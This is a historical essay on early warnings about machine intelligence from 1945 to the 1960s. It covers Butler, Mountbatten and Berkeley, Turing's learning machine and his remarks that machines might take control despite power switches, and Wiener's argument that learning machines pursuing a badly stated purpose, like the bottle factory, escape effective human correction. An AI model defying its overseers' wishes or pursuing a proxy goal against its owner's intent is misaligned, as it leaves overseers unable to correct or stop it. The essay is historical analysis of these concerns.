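# Early warnings about machine intelligence, 1945 to the 1960s, and how well AI's long record of predictions has held up

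## What people hoped and feared from "electronic brains", 1945 to 1950

Artificial intelligence is the attempt to build machines that do what people need intelligence to do. People have been making predictions about it for about as long as electronic computers have existed. Between 1945 and 1970, the British mathematician Alan Turing, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener and the British statistician I. J. Good argued that learning machines might escape human control. The behaviour of these machines changes with experience, so the designer has not specified every step. In the same decades, several founders of the field published dates by which they expected machines to match people. Other researchers have been checking such statements since the 1960s, and have made some mistakes themselves.

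The public argument began in Britain in the autumn of 1946 over the phrase "electronic brain", before the best-known of these texts appeared and before anyone had finished a computer of the modern kind.

### What the first computers could do

The fastest machine of 1946 was the ENIAC, which the University of Pennsylvania built for the US Army. Berkeley (1949), in *Giant brains; or, Machines that think*, put its speed at 5,000 additions a second. Edmund Berkeley, an American consultant who had spent ten months of 1945 and 1946 in Harvard's computing laboratory, wrote the book to explain the new machines to everyone. Harvard's machine was far slower, at three operations a second, but it could hold 72 numbers of 23 digits each.

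According to Berkeley, the machines could store and look up numbers, do arithmetic, compare a result with a given value and choose the next step accordingly, and run long sequences of such steps unattended. He also listed what they could not do: think intuitively, make bright guesses, work out all their own instructions, or perceive and interpret complicated situations outside themselves. He remarked that a fox could do everything on this second list. He expected machines to do most or all of it eventually, but gave no date.

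The item about instructions mattered most for what followed. Operators set up the ENIAC for each new problem by plugging in cables and turning switches, so its instructions sat outside its memory and the machine could not change them. In 1945 Turing and the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann each wrote up a different design, in which the instructions would sit in the same memory as the numbers. (Von Neumann's report was more abstract; Turing's, according to *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, included circuit designs, specimen programs and a cost estimate.) Once an instruction is stored as a number, the machine can do arithmetic on it. A program can work through a table by adding 1 to the address inside one of its own instructions, and in principle it can rewrite any of its steps based on what has happened so far. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), a history of an early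 chatbot, likens this to people thinking about their own thoughts, which overstates what a program does when it adds 1 to an address. But a machine that can change its own instructions makes it easy to see why people began to ask whether it could learn.

The Spectator (1951) gave the example of a program that deciphers messages by comparing each symbol with the entries in a key, one after another. It works faster if it tries the most common letters first, so it counts the letters it meets and reorders the key to match. It speeds up after a few sentences, slows down when given a message in another language, then speeds up again as it "learns" the new frequencies. The writer thought a demonstration might impress people until someone explained the secret. Yet the program fits the definition of a learning machine, because the messages determine the order of the key, even though the programmer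 wrote the rule for reordering it.

For most of the 1940s all this was on paper. In Britain, according to *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (Jones, 2016), Manchester's prototype was working from April 1949 and Cambridge's EDSAC from May 1949, while the National Physical Laboratory had only a pilot version of Turing's machine, the ACE, running in 1950.

### Machines as rulers: the older idea

The idea that machines might come to dominate people is much older than the computer. Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, set it out in an 1863 essay, "Darwin among the Machines". Butler wrote that people improve their machines every day and keep giving them more power to regulate themselves, a power that will be to machines what intellect has been to humans. In the long run, he predicted, humans will find themselves the inferior race. The essay ends by calling for the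 destruction of every machine. Butler reworked the idea in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that has destroyed its machines.

People disagree about how seriously to take *Erewhon*. Proudfoot (2015), in *Mocking AI Panic*, reads it as ridicule of people who opposed the machine age. That may be right, but the book's argument about machines doesn't depend on whether its author was sincere. It depends only on machines improving faster than people do, with no limit in sight, and they need not be conscious or hostile.

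Fiction carried the idea into the 1940s. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about catastrophe from AI, goes from Butler to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which manufactured workers, the original "robots", kill every human but one. The American writer Isaac Asimov was tired of that plot, and in his story "Runaround" (1942) he gave robots three built-in laws, ranked in order: a robot must not injure a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm; it must obey human orders, unless that breaks the first law; and it must protect itself, unless that breaks either of the others. Asimov used the laws mostly as a source of trouble. In this story, a robot gets stuck circling a pool of selenium because its drive to obey a casually worded order is exactly as strong as its drive to protect itself. Jack Williamson went further in his novelette *With Folded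 Hands* (1947), in which machines ordered to serve people and guard them from harm obey so thoroughly that they interfere with everything anybody does and lobotomize those who resist.

### The quarrel over "electronic brains"

On October 31, 1946, Admiral Lord Mountbatten spoke to about 450 radio engineers and their guests at the Savoy Hotel in London. He had recently been the Allied commander in South East Asia, and he was also a trained naval wireless specialist and the engineers' new president. The BBC carried the speech live, then kept its Home Service on the air past 11 p.m. to repeat it.

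The full text, in the Journal of the British Institution of Radio Engineers (1946), is more careful than its reputation suggests. Mountbatten said engineers now considered it possible to develop an electronic brain that would do for machinery what the semi-automatic part of the human brain does for breathing and walking. It would take in reports on current conditions and choose the action that kept them in line with general orders from above. His example of the hardware was the ENIAC, which had 18,000 valves, drew as much power as 100 electric radiators, and solved in four seconds a projectile problem that took a mathematician some ten days. He said designers were working on machines that would exercise choice and judgment, and that one could even play "a rather mediocre game of chess". Using notes by Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, he also described a desk-sized memory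 machine that a user could feed 5,000 pages a day for hundreds of years without filling it.

Mountbatten then said that the industrial revolution had released its forces before mankind's intellect and conscience were ready to direct them. He warned that if scientists and the public let that happen again, "only disaster can result". He told scientists to stop disclaiming responsibility for what became of their discoveries.

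Newspapers emphasised the electronic brain in their reports of Mountbatten's speech. Under the headline *Electric brain thinks for man*, the Daily Mail (1946) told its readers that man now had such a brain at his disposal. The reporter had some basis for this, since Mountbatten had said towards the end that the electronic brain and the memory machine were "upon us". The Press (1946) in Christchurch, New Zealand, which had printed Butler's essay 83 years earlier, included Mountbatten's remarks about chess and the desk and his rebuke to scientists. It left out his sentence about disaster, the only part of the speech where he said what would happen if people did nothing.

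The coverage soon turned darker. Proudfoot quotes newspapers of the time warning that "the controlled monster" might become "the monster in control" and reduce people to "degenerate serfs". Oxford University Press's *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 blog article, adds predictions of mass redundancy and a verdict that the pilot ACE was nearly as frightening as the atom bomb. Neither piece names the newspapers, so the quotations show the tone of the alarm better than how common it was. Some scientists were uneasy too. In 1948 William Grey Walter, a British brain researcher who built small robots, spoke of "something sinister" in the new machines. In America, Wiener's *Cybernetics* appeared the same year, and the October issue of *Amazing Stories* ran Blade's *The Brain* (1948), about a giant thinking machine billed as a greater weapon than the atom bomb.

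Hopes were just as high, and some came from the people building the machines. The South China Morning Post's *Slice of Life* column reprints a 1947 report in which Maurice Wilkes, head of the Cambridge laboratory, said the EDSAC might make discoveries in astronomy and atomic physics and "may even solve economic and philosophical problems too difficult for us". The support he offered was that its memory would hold 500 numbers, compared with 20 in the ENIAC. In October 1947, a New Zealand newspaper item headed *Mechanical Brain* announced that the machine was complete, nineteen months before it first ran.

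The most persistent objector was Douglas Hartree, who could claim to know the machines as well as anyone in Britain. His article on the ENIAC had appeared in *Nature* (1946) less than three weeks before Mountbatten's speech. A week after the speech, he wrote to *The Times* to call "electronic brain" a misleading term. His main point, quoted in Gonçalves (2024), *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, was that these machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do" by their operators. On the BBC that December, Hartree allowed that a machine able to test a result and branch on it had "a limited amount of judgement", but he insisted that the programmer had to think out every possible course beforehand. In 1949 he cited Ada Lovelace, who had written in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer had no pretensions to originate anything.

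Hartree was concerned about more than wording. In *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, Gonçalves writes that one side in the dispute with Turing linked talk of thinking machines with a fashion for decrying human reason, a path that "leads straight to Nazism".

Others joined Hartree in 1949, including the Manchester neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who held that intelligence arises from the nervous systems of animals. The Spectator (1949) reported a warning that the EDSAC "is not a mechanical brain", and Science News (1949) made the same point to American readers in the headline *Electronic Brains Must Be Told What to Think*.

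Some of the brain talk in the newspapers came from scientists. Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist and Turing's director at the National Physical Laboratory, told BBC listeners nine days after Mountbatten's speech that the ACE should correspond to "a rather higher level of the brain" than the American machines. Jones finds no anxiety in Darwin's broadcast.

Hartree was right about the machines of 1946, but his point is weaker as an argument about what machines could ever do. The letter-counting program shows why. Its programmer wrote every rule, but cannot predict the order of the key next week without knowing what messages will arrive. A machine can therefore follow its instructions without its programmer knowing what it will do, and Hartree's argument depends on the programmer knowing. Turing challenged this assumption between 1947 and 1951.

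The quarrel also left the more practical fears unchanged, because a machine could aim a missile or replace a clerk without thinking in any sense Jefferson would accept.

### Berkeley's plan for social control

Berkeley took up those practical fears in the last chapter of *Giant Brains*. He accepted the word "brain", arguing that a machine that calculates, concludes and chooses can think, because people call that behaviour thinking. But the chapter does not depend on that claim. He first argued that people build computers in order to act on the results, so he treated the computer and whatever it steers as one thing, the "robot machine". He was answering the comforting view that a computer only produces information, and that information harms nobody.

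Berkeley saw two dangers, physical harm and unemployment. After retelling *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.*, he doubted that robot machines would ever threaten people "of their own 'free will'", but thought the danger would become great as soon as antisocial people could get at the controls. Scientists had already used the big computers on problems about atomic explosives and guided missiles. On unemployment, he asked what a worker would do when a machine made years of acquired skill worthless, and who a businessman would sell to if half the customers had lost their jobs.

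His remedies come in a section on what society would do "if men were reasonable":

- Private owners would run most robot machines under public regulation, as they ran railroads and banks.
- The Department of Defense would closely control American work on guided missiles and automatic gunfire.
- An international agency, perhaps part of the United Nations, would inspect the factories able to make such weapons. It would also inspect the problems that people were solving on giant brains.
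- A rule along the lines of a tax code would split the profits of automation between the inventors and everyone else, with help for workers whom the machines displaced, lower prices, and money for research.

The inspection of problems is the boldest item, since officials would ask laboratories what their computers are working on. To show that there could be plenty to share, Berkeley pointed to American industry, whose production index rose from 109 in 1939 to 239 in 1943 while employment rose only from 45 million to 52.5 million. Much of the extra output was weapons for the war, so the figures are better evidence of what factories can produce than of what the public would get in peacetime.

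He then called the scheme "glaringly impractical", because people are mostly not reasonable. He expected ignorance to shrink with time, but worried more about prejudice and about loyalties that stop at the national border. He could think of no organised group with both the power and the vision for the job. Part of the United Nations might have some of the vision, but it lacked the power. In the end he proposed a public body for study, education, advice "and some measure of control", a sort of Atomic Energy Commission, Bacterial Defense Commission, Mental Health Commission and Robot Machine Commission in one. He did not specify its powers, members or budget.

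In the first chapter of his book, Berkeley expects that machines will probably come to determine all their own instructions. In the last, he worries about who holds the controls but, oddly, never asks what happens to those controls once machines instruct themselves. Turing, Wiener and Good each started from that question.

### Date forecasts and warnings

*Giant Brains* contains both a date forecast and a warning, the two kinds of prediction that fill the later record. A date forecast is a claim that a certain kind of machine will exist by or around a certain time. Berkeley wrote that "in a few years" there would probably be machines that know what is in libraries and can quickly tell people where to find things. A warning is a conditional prediction of a certain harm if machines of some kind exist and people use them in some way. Berkeley's sentence about antisocial people at the controls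 is an example, and it mentions no year. Muehlhauser makes much the same distinction in his timeline, which collects arguments about catastrophe and leaves out predictions of when AI will arrive.

A date forecast is fairly easy to grade. "A few years" is loose, but allow Berkeley ten and the deadline is 1959. No machine of 1959 knew what was in the libraries, so the forecast failed, and it stays failed even though such machines came later. The calendar does the work. (Some forecasts run the other way. Turing said in 1952 that it would be at least 100 years before a machine passed his test for thinking, which is wrong if one passes before 2052.)

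Ten or fifty quiet years after 1949 are little evidence for or against Berkeley's warning unless antisocial people controlled powerful robot machines during that time. Anyone grading the warning has to establish first whether that condition was met, and then whether the harm followed. If the condition was never met, the warning is untested rather than wrong. People may also heed a warning. If governments guard the controls because of it and nothing terrible happens, the quiet years count partly in its favour.

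Judging a warning by its condition rather than by a date could easily become an excuse. If the condition is vague enough, its author can say forever that it has not been met yet. Mountbatten's is close to that vague, because nobody has a way to measure the gap between what machines can do and the ability of mankind's intellect and conscience to direct them. So a warning should be excused from having a date only to the extent that its author said, in terms an outsider could check, what would have to be true first. Several authors in the following decades made both conditional warnings and dated predictions. In those cases, a missed date is evidence about the author's sense of timing but does not test the warning.

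## Turing on learning machines that might take control, 1950 to 1952

Between 1950 and 1952, Turing gave dates for machines that could pass as people in typed conversation, and he told audiences that machines might one day take control. He explained his reasoning for the second claim most fully in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a lecture to the '51 Society, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. The philosopher Jack Copeland included it in *The Essential Turing* (2004), a collection of Turing's papers.

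### A machine that goes to school

Turing disputed the common claim that "You cannot make a machine to think for you." The most technical argument for it relied on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, which implies that any machine that must never be wrong will fail to answer some mathematical questions. According to the argument, a mathematician could still answer them. Turing accepted the theorem but rejected the requirement that a machine never be wrong. He thought mathematicians couldn't avoid making mistakes if they were sometimes to find an entirely new method, and that an intelligent machine would have to be free to make mistakes too.

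Such a machine needs some way to correct itself. Turing conceded that engineers could make a machine elaborate enough to do well on any given range of tests, but said it would reveal itself as a machine by repeating the same sort of mistake. He proposed starting with a comparatively simple machine and educating it. It would have no hands or feet, would converse in English by typewriter, and would spend most of its time on chess, Go and possibly bridge.

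Turing worried that someone who knew the machine's mechanism could cheat by choosing lessons that merely assembled a design worked out in advance. He thought this almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine. So he wanted the teaching done by a highly competent schoolmaster who was forbidden any detailed knowledge of the machine's inner workings. A mechanic could keep the machine running and, if he suspected a fault, return it to an earlier state and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lessons, but he could not teach. Turing would have dropped these rules during the experimental stages, since they only served to prove that the mechanic was honest. He did not mention that, under these rules, nobody who shaped the machine's behaviour would know how it worked.

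The machine's memory would be a chronological list of every statement made to it or by it, and every move and card played. It would also keep "indexes of experiences" to search that list. One index might list when each word had appeared, and another the patterns of pieces on a Go board. Late in its education, the machine might also record parts of its own internal state, and so begin to remember "what its thoughts had been".

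To make a choice, the machine looks up features of its present situation in the indexes, finds what it did in similar situations, and checks how that turned out. Past results will often conflict, and Turing's first rule was to follow the majority. If leading a king at bridge had gone well in three similar hands and badly in two, the machine would lead the king. He expected an advanced machine to investigate the question for itself and arrive at a better rule.

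This depends on the machine having some idea of a good outcome, so Turing gave the schoolmaster two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. The machine would come to treat conditions that had often accompanied pleasure as desirable, and those that had often accompanied pain as undesirable. An angry remark from the schoolmaster might become so ominous that he no longer had to "apply the cane". Turing presented this as a convenience for the teacher, but it also means that a well-educated machine acts on likes and dislikes that nobody entered directly.

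### Ten faked choices

The last component is a tape of random 0s and 1s, in equal quantities, which the machine uses to make choices. Two machines with the same schooling could therefore turn out differently. An experimenter could also replace some of the random digits with chosen ones, and so interfere by a measurable amount.

In Turing's example, the digits at ten particular places on the machine's tape are chosen deliberately. Each digit has two possible values, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely combinations. If a machine with ten chosen digits develops well, about one machine in 1,024 should develop as well without interference, because its tape happens to hold the same ten digits. Turing wrote "or more", presumably because other sequences might work just as well. A machine could therefore get by luck whatever it gains from the ten faked choices. A match would be far less likely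 with twenty chosen digits, at about one tape in a million.

Turing cautioned that "degree of development" is subjective, so nobody can count exactly how many machines have reached it. He added that the faked machine may also have been lucky in its other choices, in which case fewer than one in 1,024 machines would equal it.

### From learning to control

In the final paragraph, Turing asked his audience to assume "for the sake of argument" that such machines were a genuine possibility. He expected great opposition, especially from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He thought this fear was probably mistaken, because the intellectuals would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. Machine thinking, once started, would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He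 concluded that people should expect the machines to take control "at some stage", as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

Turing had argued for the earlier steps, giving reasons why an intelligent machine must be fallible and must learn, and he sketched a mechanism by which it might learn. The sketch does not show that the mechanism would reach human ability, and Turing did not claim that it did, which is why the last paragraph begins with an assumption.

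Turing mostly asserted, without much argument, that machines would soon overtake people. Not dying and being able to talk to each other are good reasons to think that machines could accumulate knowledge, since human experts take much of theirs to the grave, but they don't show that this would happen quickly. He came closer to giving a reason in a BBC discussion in January 1952, Newman, Turing and colleagues (1952), *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, where he hoped for "a sort of snowball effect", in which the more a machine has learnt, the easier it should be to teach it the next thing. But he also told the other speakers that when he had tried to teach a machine some simple operation, it learnt so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching. When Jefferson, the neurosurgeon, asked whether Turing or the machine had been learning, Turing supposed that they both had.

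The weakest step in Turing's argument is the one from greater intelligence to control. The machine in his lecture plays games and types. For machines like that to take control, either they would have to want power and find a way to get it, or people would have to hand over decisions because the machines decided better. Turing argued for neither and referred his audience to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

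### Switching off the power

On May 15, 1951, Turing spoke on BBC radio's Third Programme, in a series that also included Hartree. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* he responded to Hartree's objection to talk of electronic brains. Turing agreed that a machine can do only what people order it to do, but said they need not know the consequences of their orders, just as someone planting a seed need not understand germination. If a program did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he would say that the machine had originated it.

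This answer to Hartree also bears on control, although Turing did not make the connection. If people cannot foresee what a machine will do, they cannot rely on approving its actions in advance and must be able to correct or stop it later.

Turing said that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people could keep machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he thought they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede humans. Nobody worries about that, he said, because pigs and rats have not been getting much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was much closer. If it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium, and he called it "remote but not astronomically remote".

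Turing mentioned the power switch in a clause beginning "even if". He assumed for the sake of argument that it might work, and did not consider whether a more intelligent machine would let anyone use it. His point was that people would have lost their standing even if it did work.

Turing introduced the passage as an account of "irrational arguments" against thinking machines. He was criticising people who concluded that machines could not think because they disliked the idea, since disliking an idea is no evidence that it is false. But he also said the danger itself was "certainly something which can give us anxiety".

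### Was he serious?

No recording of the broadcasts survives, according to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, a site by Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, so nobody can settle the question by listening. Historians have only the scripts, and they disagree.

In his introduction to the '51 Society lecture, Copeland calls the vision of machines taking control "comic-strip stuff". He adds that it shows how well Turing grasped the potential of computers when the only ones that existed were tiny. These remarks assess the prediction but don't settle whether Turing believed it.

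Proudfoot goes further and argues that Turing was making fun of the fear of out-of-control machines. The Oxford University Press article gives the fullest case for this reading. Its writer takes Turing's mention of Samuel Butler's satire *Erewhon* as a signal that his remarks about the power switch, the pig and the rat were ironic, and takes the word "remote" as his serious opinion. But Turing mentioned *Erewhon* in the '51 Society lecture, while the power switch and the animals come from the BBC talk, where he did not mention Butler. The article also leaves out the rest of the sentence containing "remote", which continues with "but not astronomically remote" and the remark about anxiety. The full sentence is hard to read as reassurance.

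Gonçalves (2020), in his doctoral thesis, writes that the future Turing foresaw may be seen as a dystopia as much as a utopia. He has since argued that Turing's jokes are satire, aimed mainly at intellectuals who would protect their positions. A lecture Turing gave in 1947 is good evidence for this. In it he predicted that the "masters" who planned a computer's work might refuse to let it replace them, and would make excuses in "well chosen gibberish". His 1951 jab at intellectuals is plainly the same joke. The satirical reading fits the BBC talk less well, because there the whole species is humbled.

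Turing also liked to provoke. His friend Robin Gandy, a logician, described the 1950 paper on thinking machines as "propaganda" meant to make people take the subject seriously. Gandy remembered Turing reading parts of it aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle.

Turing probably believed his prediction even though he giggled at it, since he made much the same claim to two audiences and said in the BBC talk how far off the danger was. The claim is a warning about what would happen if machines came to think better than people. Yet he recommended no precautions, and he ended the talk by hoping that trying to build a thinking machine would help people find out how they themselves think.

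### The imitation game and three forecasts

Turing was more exact about conversation. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

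In the version that became famous, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person and may ask about any subject. In one of Turing's specimen conversations, the interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of a sonnet, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The machine may lie, or pause over a sum and get it wrong. Turing offered the game as a criterion for thinking, not a definition, and allowed that a machine might think so differently from a person that it would fail.

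Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers could be programmed to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He assumed a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes. Copeland's quotation of the forecast omits the storage figure, but *The Imitation Game*, a chapter of a KubeDojo online course, includes it.

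Turing's prediction that the interrogator would have a 70% chance of being right implies a 30% error rate. Copeland notes that some commentators have reversed the numbers and had Turing predict that machines would deceive the interrogator 70% of the time. The interrogator knows that one of the two players is a machine, so guessing would produce errors 50% of the time. Turing was therefore predicting a good imitation rather than a perfect one. His own standard depends on how often interrogators are wrong when a man imitates a woman, but he gave no figure for that, so we can't tell whether a 30% error rate would meet it.

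His second forecast in the same paper was about language. He expected that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted" (text reproduced at organism.earth).

In the January 1952 discussion, Turing described a test in which a jury questions one hidden candidate at a time, sometimes a machine and sometimes a man. The jurors must not be experts on machines, and the machine passes if it fools "a considerable proportion" of them. The mathematician Max Newman, Turing's colleague at Manchester, supposed it would be a long time before a machine stood "any chance with no questions barred". Turing replied, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say."

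That remark was probably prepared, though it sounds offhand. Proudfoot, who worked from the BBC scripts, reports the same figure in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. She explains that the speakers were reading prepared remarks, which all four had revised before the broadcast.

Between the two, in the BBC talk of May 1951, Turing made another forecast that gets much less attention.

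| | 1950 paper | May 1951 talk | January 1952 discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | In about fifty years | End of the century | At least 100 years away |
| Questioning | Five minutes | Like an oral examination, but typed; no time limit given | No questions barred; no time limit given |
| Judge | An average interrogator | Not specified | A jury without experts on machines |
| Result | At most 70% correct identifications | "Extremely difficult to guess" which is the machine | A considerable proportion of the jury deceived |

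The forecasts of 1950 and 1952 can both be right, because a machine that fools 30% of people for five minutes around the year 2000 might still have no chance against a jury with no time limit. Copeland reads them this way, and restates the later forecast as a claim that no machine before 2052 will deceive jurors as often as a man imitating a woman does. In the broadcast, however, Turing did not mention that comparison, and Newman had asked when a machine would stand any chance at all.

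The one-at-a-time format may also make the later test harder for a machine to pass. Jurors determined not to be fooled can call everyone a machine, which they cannot do when they know exactly one of two players is human. Copeland cites a January 2000 contest in which judges mistook people for computers ten times and never mistook a computer for a person.

Turing's forecast of May 1951 is harder to reconcile with his others. Proudfoot calls it a myth that he expected a machine to pass his test around the beginning of this century. She is right about the 1950 paper, which forecast only that interrogators would be wrong at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning. But in 1951 he thought it probable that by the end of the twentieth century people would find it extremely difficult to tell a machine's answers from a man's in a searching examination. Eight months later he said it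 would take at least 100 years. He may have meant a much easier examination in 1951 than his description suggests, but more likely he had become more cautious or had never settled on a date. He did tell his listeners in 1951 that his forecast was only his opinion, and that there was "plenty of room for others".

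## Wiener on machines given the wrong purpose, and the replies, 1949 to 1964

Turing told audiences that machines might one day take control, but he barely explained how. Norbert Wiener, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), partly explained how in 1960, and his explanation applies even to a machine less intelligent than its owner. In the late 1940s he had worried mainly about what employers and governments would do with automatic machines.

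During the war Wiener worked on a mathematical theory of prediction to make anti-aircraft fire more accurate. Afterwards he refused all military work. His book *Cybernetics* (1948) gave its name to a new science of communication and control in animals and machines. Much of that science concerns feedback, in which a machine measures the result of its own action and corrects the next one. A simple example is the governor on a steam engine, whose spinning balls rise when the engine runs too fast and move a lever that cuts off some steam.

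### Slave labour and genies

In 1949 the New York Times asked Wiener to describe the "ultimate machine age", and Wiener (1949) wrote *The Machine Age* in response. The newspaper's Sunday editor disliked the first draft and asked for another, but the Times never printed the essay. An independent scholar found it in MIT's archives in December 2012.

In the essay, Wiener predicted factories with almost no employees and warned of "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". In extracts that Vice reprinted, he also wrote that every degree of independence people give a learning machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes", and that the genie will not willingly go back into the bottle. He already feared losing control of machines in 1949, but he gave little argument for that fear beyond the image of the genie. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* credits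 the essay with more, including a quotation about a machine that wins a war game on points while sacrificing national survival. That quotation matches Wiener's 1960 article almost word for word.

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) discussed the social questions for general readers. He called the first edition a protest against "this inhuman use of human beings", meaning organisations in which all the orders come from above and nothing goes back up. The revised edition of 1954 describes an automatic factory in which a central computer takes readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers and controls motors and valves. Wiener thought a computer good enough for the job might cost only a few thousand dollars once manufacturers settled on a design. He expected it to replace clerks as readily as manual workers, though he did not expect it to reach the corner grocery.

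Wiener also forecast that the new tools would take ten to twenty years to come into their own, or less than five if there was another major war. He called the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor" and argued that anyone who competes with slaves has to accept their conditions. He predicted that the resulting unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke". By 1954 he was slightly more hopeful than in 1950, because he had met business managers who seemed to take the danger seriously.

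Wiener was less worried about machines taking control in the 1954 edition than in the unpublished essay. Reviewing *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde*, the Dominican friar Dubarle had imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine that would collect data on a population and work out the State's best move. Wiener replied that there was no danger of such a machine taking control by itself, because it was too crude to show even a thousandth of a human being's independent purpose. He thought the danger was that a few people would use it to control the rest.

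In the same chapter, Wiener wrote that if the designer of a chess machine lets it learn but does not fix the rules of chess as constraints, it may change without notice into a machine doing a totally different task. This remark points towards his later argument. He then cited two stories. In "The Monkey's Paw", by the English writer W. W. Jacobs, a father wishes on a talisman for a sum of money and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. In the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman breaks the seal on a bottle and lets out an angry genie. Wiener said there were game-playing machines of both the monkey's-paw type and the bottled-genie type.

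Wiener kept using both stories without distinguishing them, and much of the later quarrel depends on the difference. The monkey's paw causes trouble by granting exactly what its owner unwisely asks for, while the genie has intentions of his own.

### A program that beat its programmer

By the end of the 1950s Wiener could point to a working example. Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, had written a program that learned to play checkers (draughts). It could not try every line of play, as Burck (1964), in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, put the number of choices in a game at 10⁴⁰. Instead, the program looked a few moves ahead, considered the opponent's replies, and scored the positions it might reach.

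Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book based partly on lectures, explained the scoring with three features of a position: how much of the board a player commands, how freely the pieces can move, and how many pieces are left. The program multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and makes the legal move with the highest total. Wiener gave 9:4:4 and 10:3:2 as two possible sets of weights. The small change matters more than it seems to. Here are two invented moves, with the gain that each brings in every feature:

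| | Command | Mobility | Pieces | Total at 9:4:4 | Total at 10:3:2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 30 |
| Move B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 30 | 28 |

With the old weights the program plays B, and with the new ones it plays A.

A program with fixed weights has what Wiener called a rigid personality, and a trick that beats it once will always beat it. Samuel's program could change its weights. In Wiener's account, it stops after a game or a series of games and uses the record to score the weights themselves. It looks for weights that give high totals to positions common in won games and low totals to positions common in lost ones, then plays on with those. According to Burck, a second routine had the program store past positions and their outcomes. Samuel wrote the rule for changing the weights, but the resulting weights depended on the games, much as the order of the key in the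 letter-counting program of 1951 depended on the messages.

Wiener reported in 1960 that after 10 to 20 hours of play, Samuel's checkers program was markedly better than Samuel, who had written it. Wiener later added that Samuel was no expert at checkers, and that with a little instruction and practice he was able to beat the program again. *Fortune* reported in October 1964 that the program "now consistently beats him", but perhaps the two accounts refer to different versions. Wiener also said the program was clumsy at finishing off an opponent, because it used the same strategy when the board was nearly empty as when it was full. Chess was harder still, since the opening, middle and end of a game need different strategies. Wiener's friends in the field expected master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make his own forecast.

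Wiener thought machines like this "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. The word "completely" is important, because Samuel could still stop his program whenever he liked, and it never did anything except play checkers. But he could no longer predict its moves, even in a game simple enough for anyone to see who was winning.

### The argument of 1960

Wiener presented his argument to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago on December 27, 1959, and *Science* printed it the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins with the objection of Lovelace and Hartree that nothing can come out of a machine which people have not put into it. Wiener thought it dangerous that people who believed this tended to assume they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

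His case against that assumption starts with learning. A designer who writes down a fixed policy knows what the policy is. If the machine revises its policy from experience, the designer knows only the rule for revising it. Wiener arranged such machines in levels. At the lowest the policy is rigid, at the next the policy improves with learning, and he could see no definite limit to how many levels engineers might add. As they add them, the designer and operator lose an effective understanding of how the machine reaches many of its conclusions. (For the checkers program this is a bit strong, because Samuel could have printed out the weights and read them. But a list of weights does not tell its reader what the program will do twelve moves into a game.)

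Wiener granted that people can probably come to understand any machine they build, sooner or later. But a machine can finish its task long before anyone has worked out how it was doing it, and then any criticism comes too late to prevent harm. He compared this to a driver who sees the wall and reaches for the brake after the car has hit it. This can happen just because the machine is fast and people are slow, even if the machine is no cleverer than they are. Wiener believed that the human brain would remain better than the machine at some level for a long time.

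The obvious way to deal with such a machine is to switch it off. Turing had mentioned this briefly, and Wiener examined what a person needs in order to do it well. Human action depends on feedback, he argued, so a person needs to know when it is time to stop the machine. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because the muscles and tendons no longer send signals about the body's position. Ataxia can disable a person as badly as paralysis does, and an operator who has a working switch but no timely information about the machine is similarly disabled.

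A badly stated purpose does limited harm when people can watch the machine and correct it, because they notice the first bad results and change the instructions. If they cannot interfere effectively once the machine has started, the instructions have to be right from the beginning. In that case, Wiener wrote, we had better be sure that we have given it the purpose we really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

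### The bottle factory

In Wiener's plainest example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity. By the time he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, an enormous stock of unsaleable bottles has bankrupted him.

Suppose the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day and customers buy 60,000. The other 40,000 go into the warehouse, so 7.2 million pile up in 180 days. The factory is still running superbly by the measure in the program. If the controlling machine also learns, it will get better at making bottles nobody wants. The machine is working properly and following its instructions. The owner wanted profit but asked for output, which was a good enough stand-in for profit as long as the bottles were selling.

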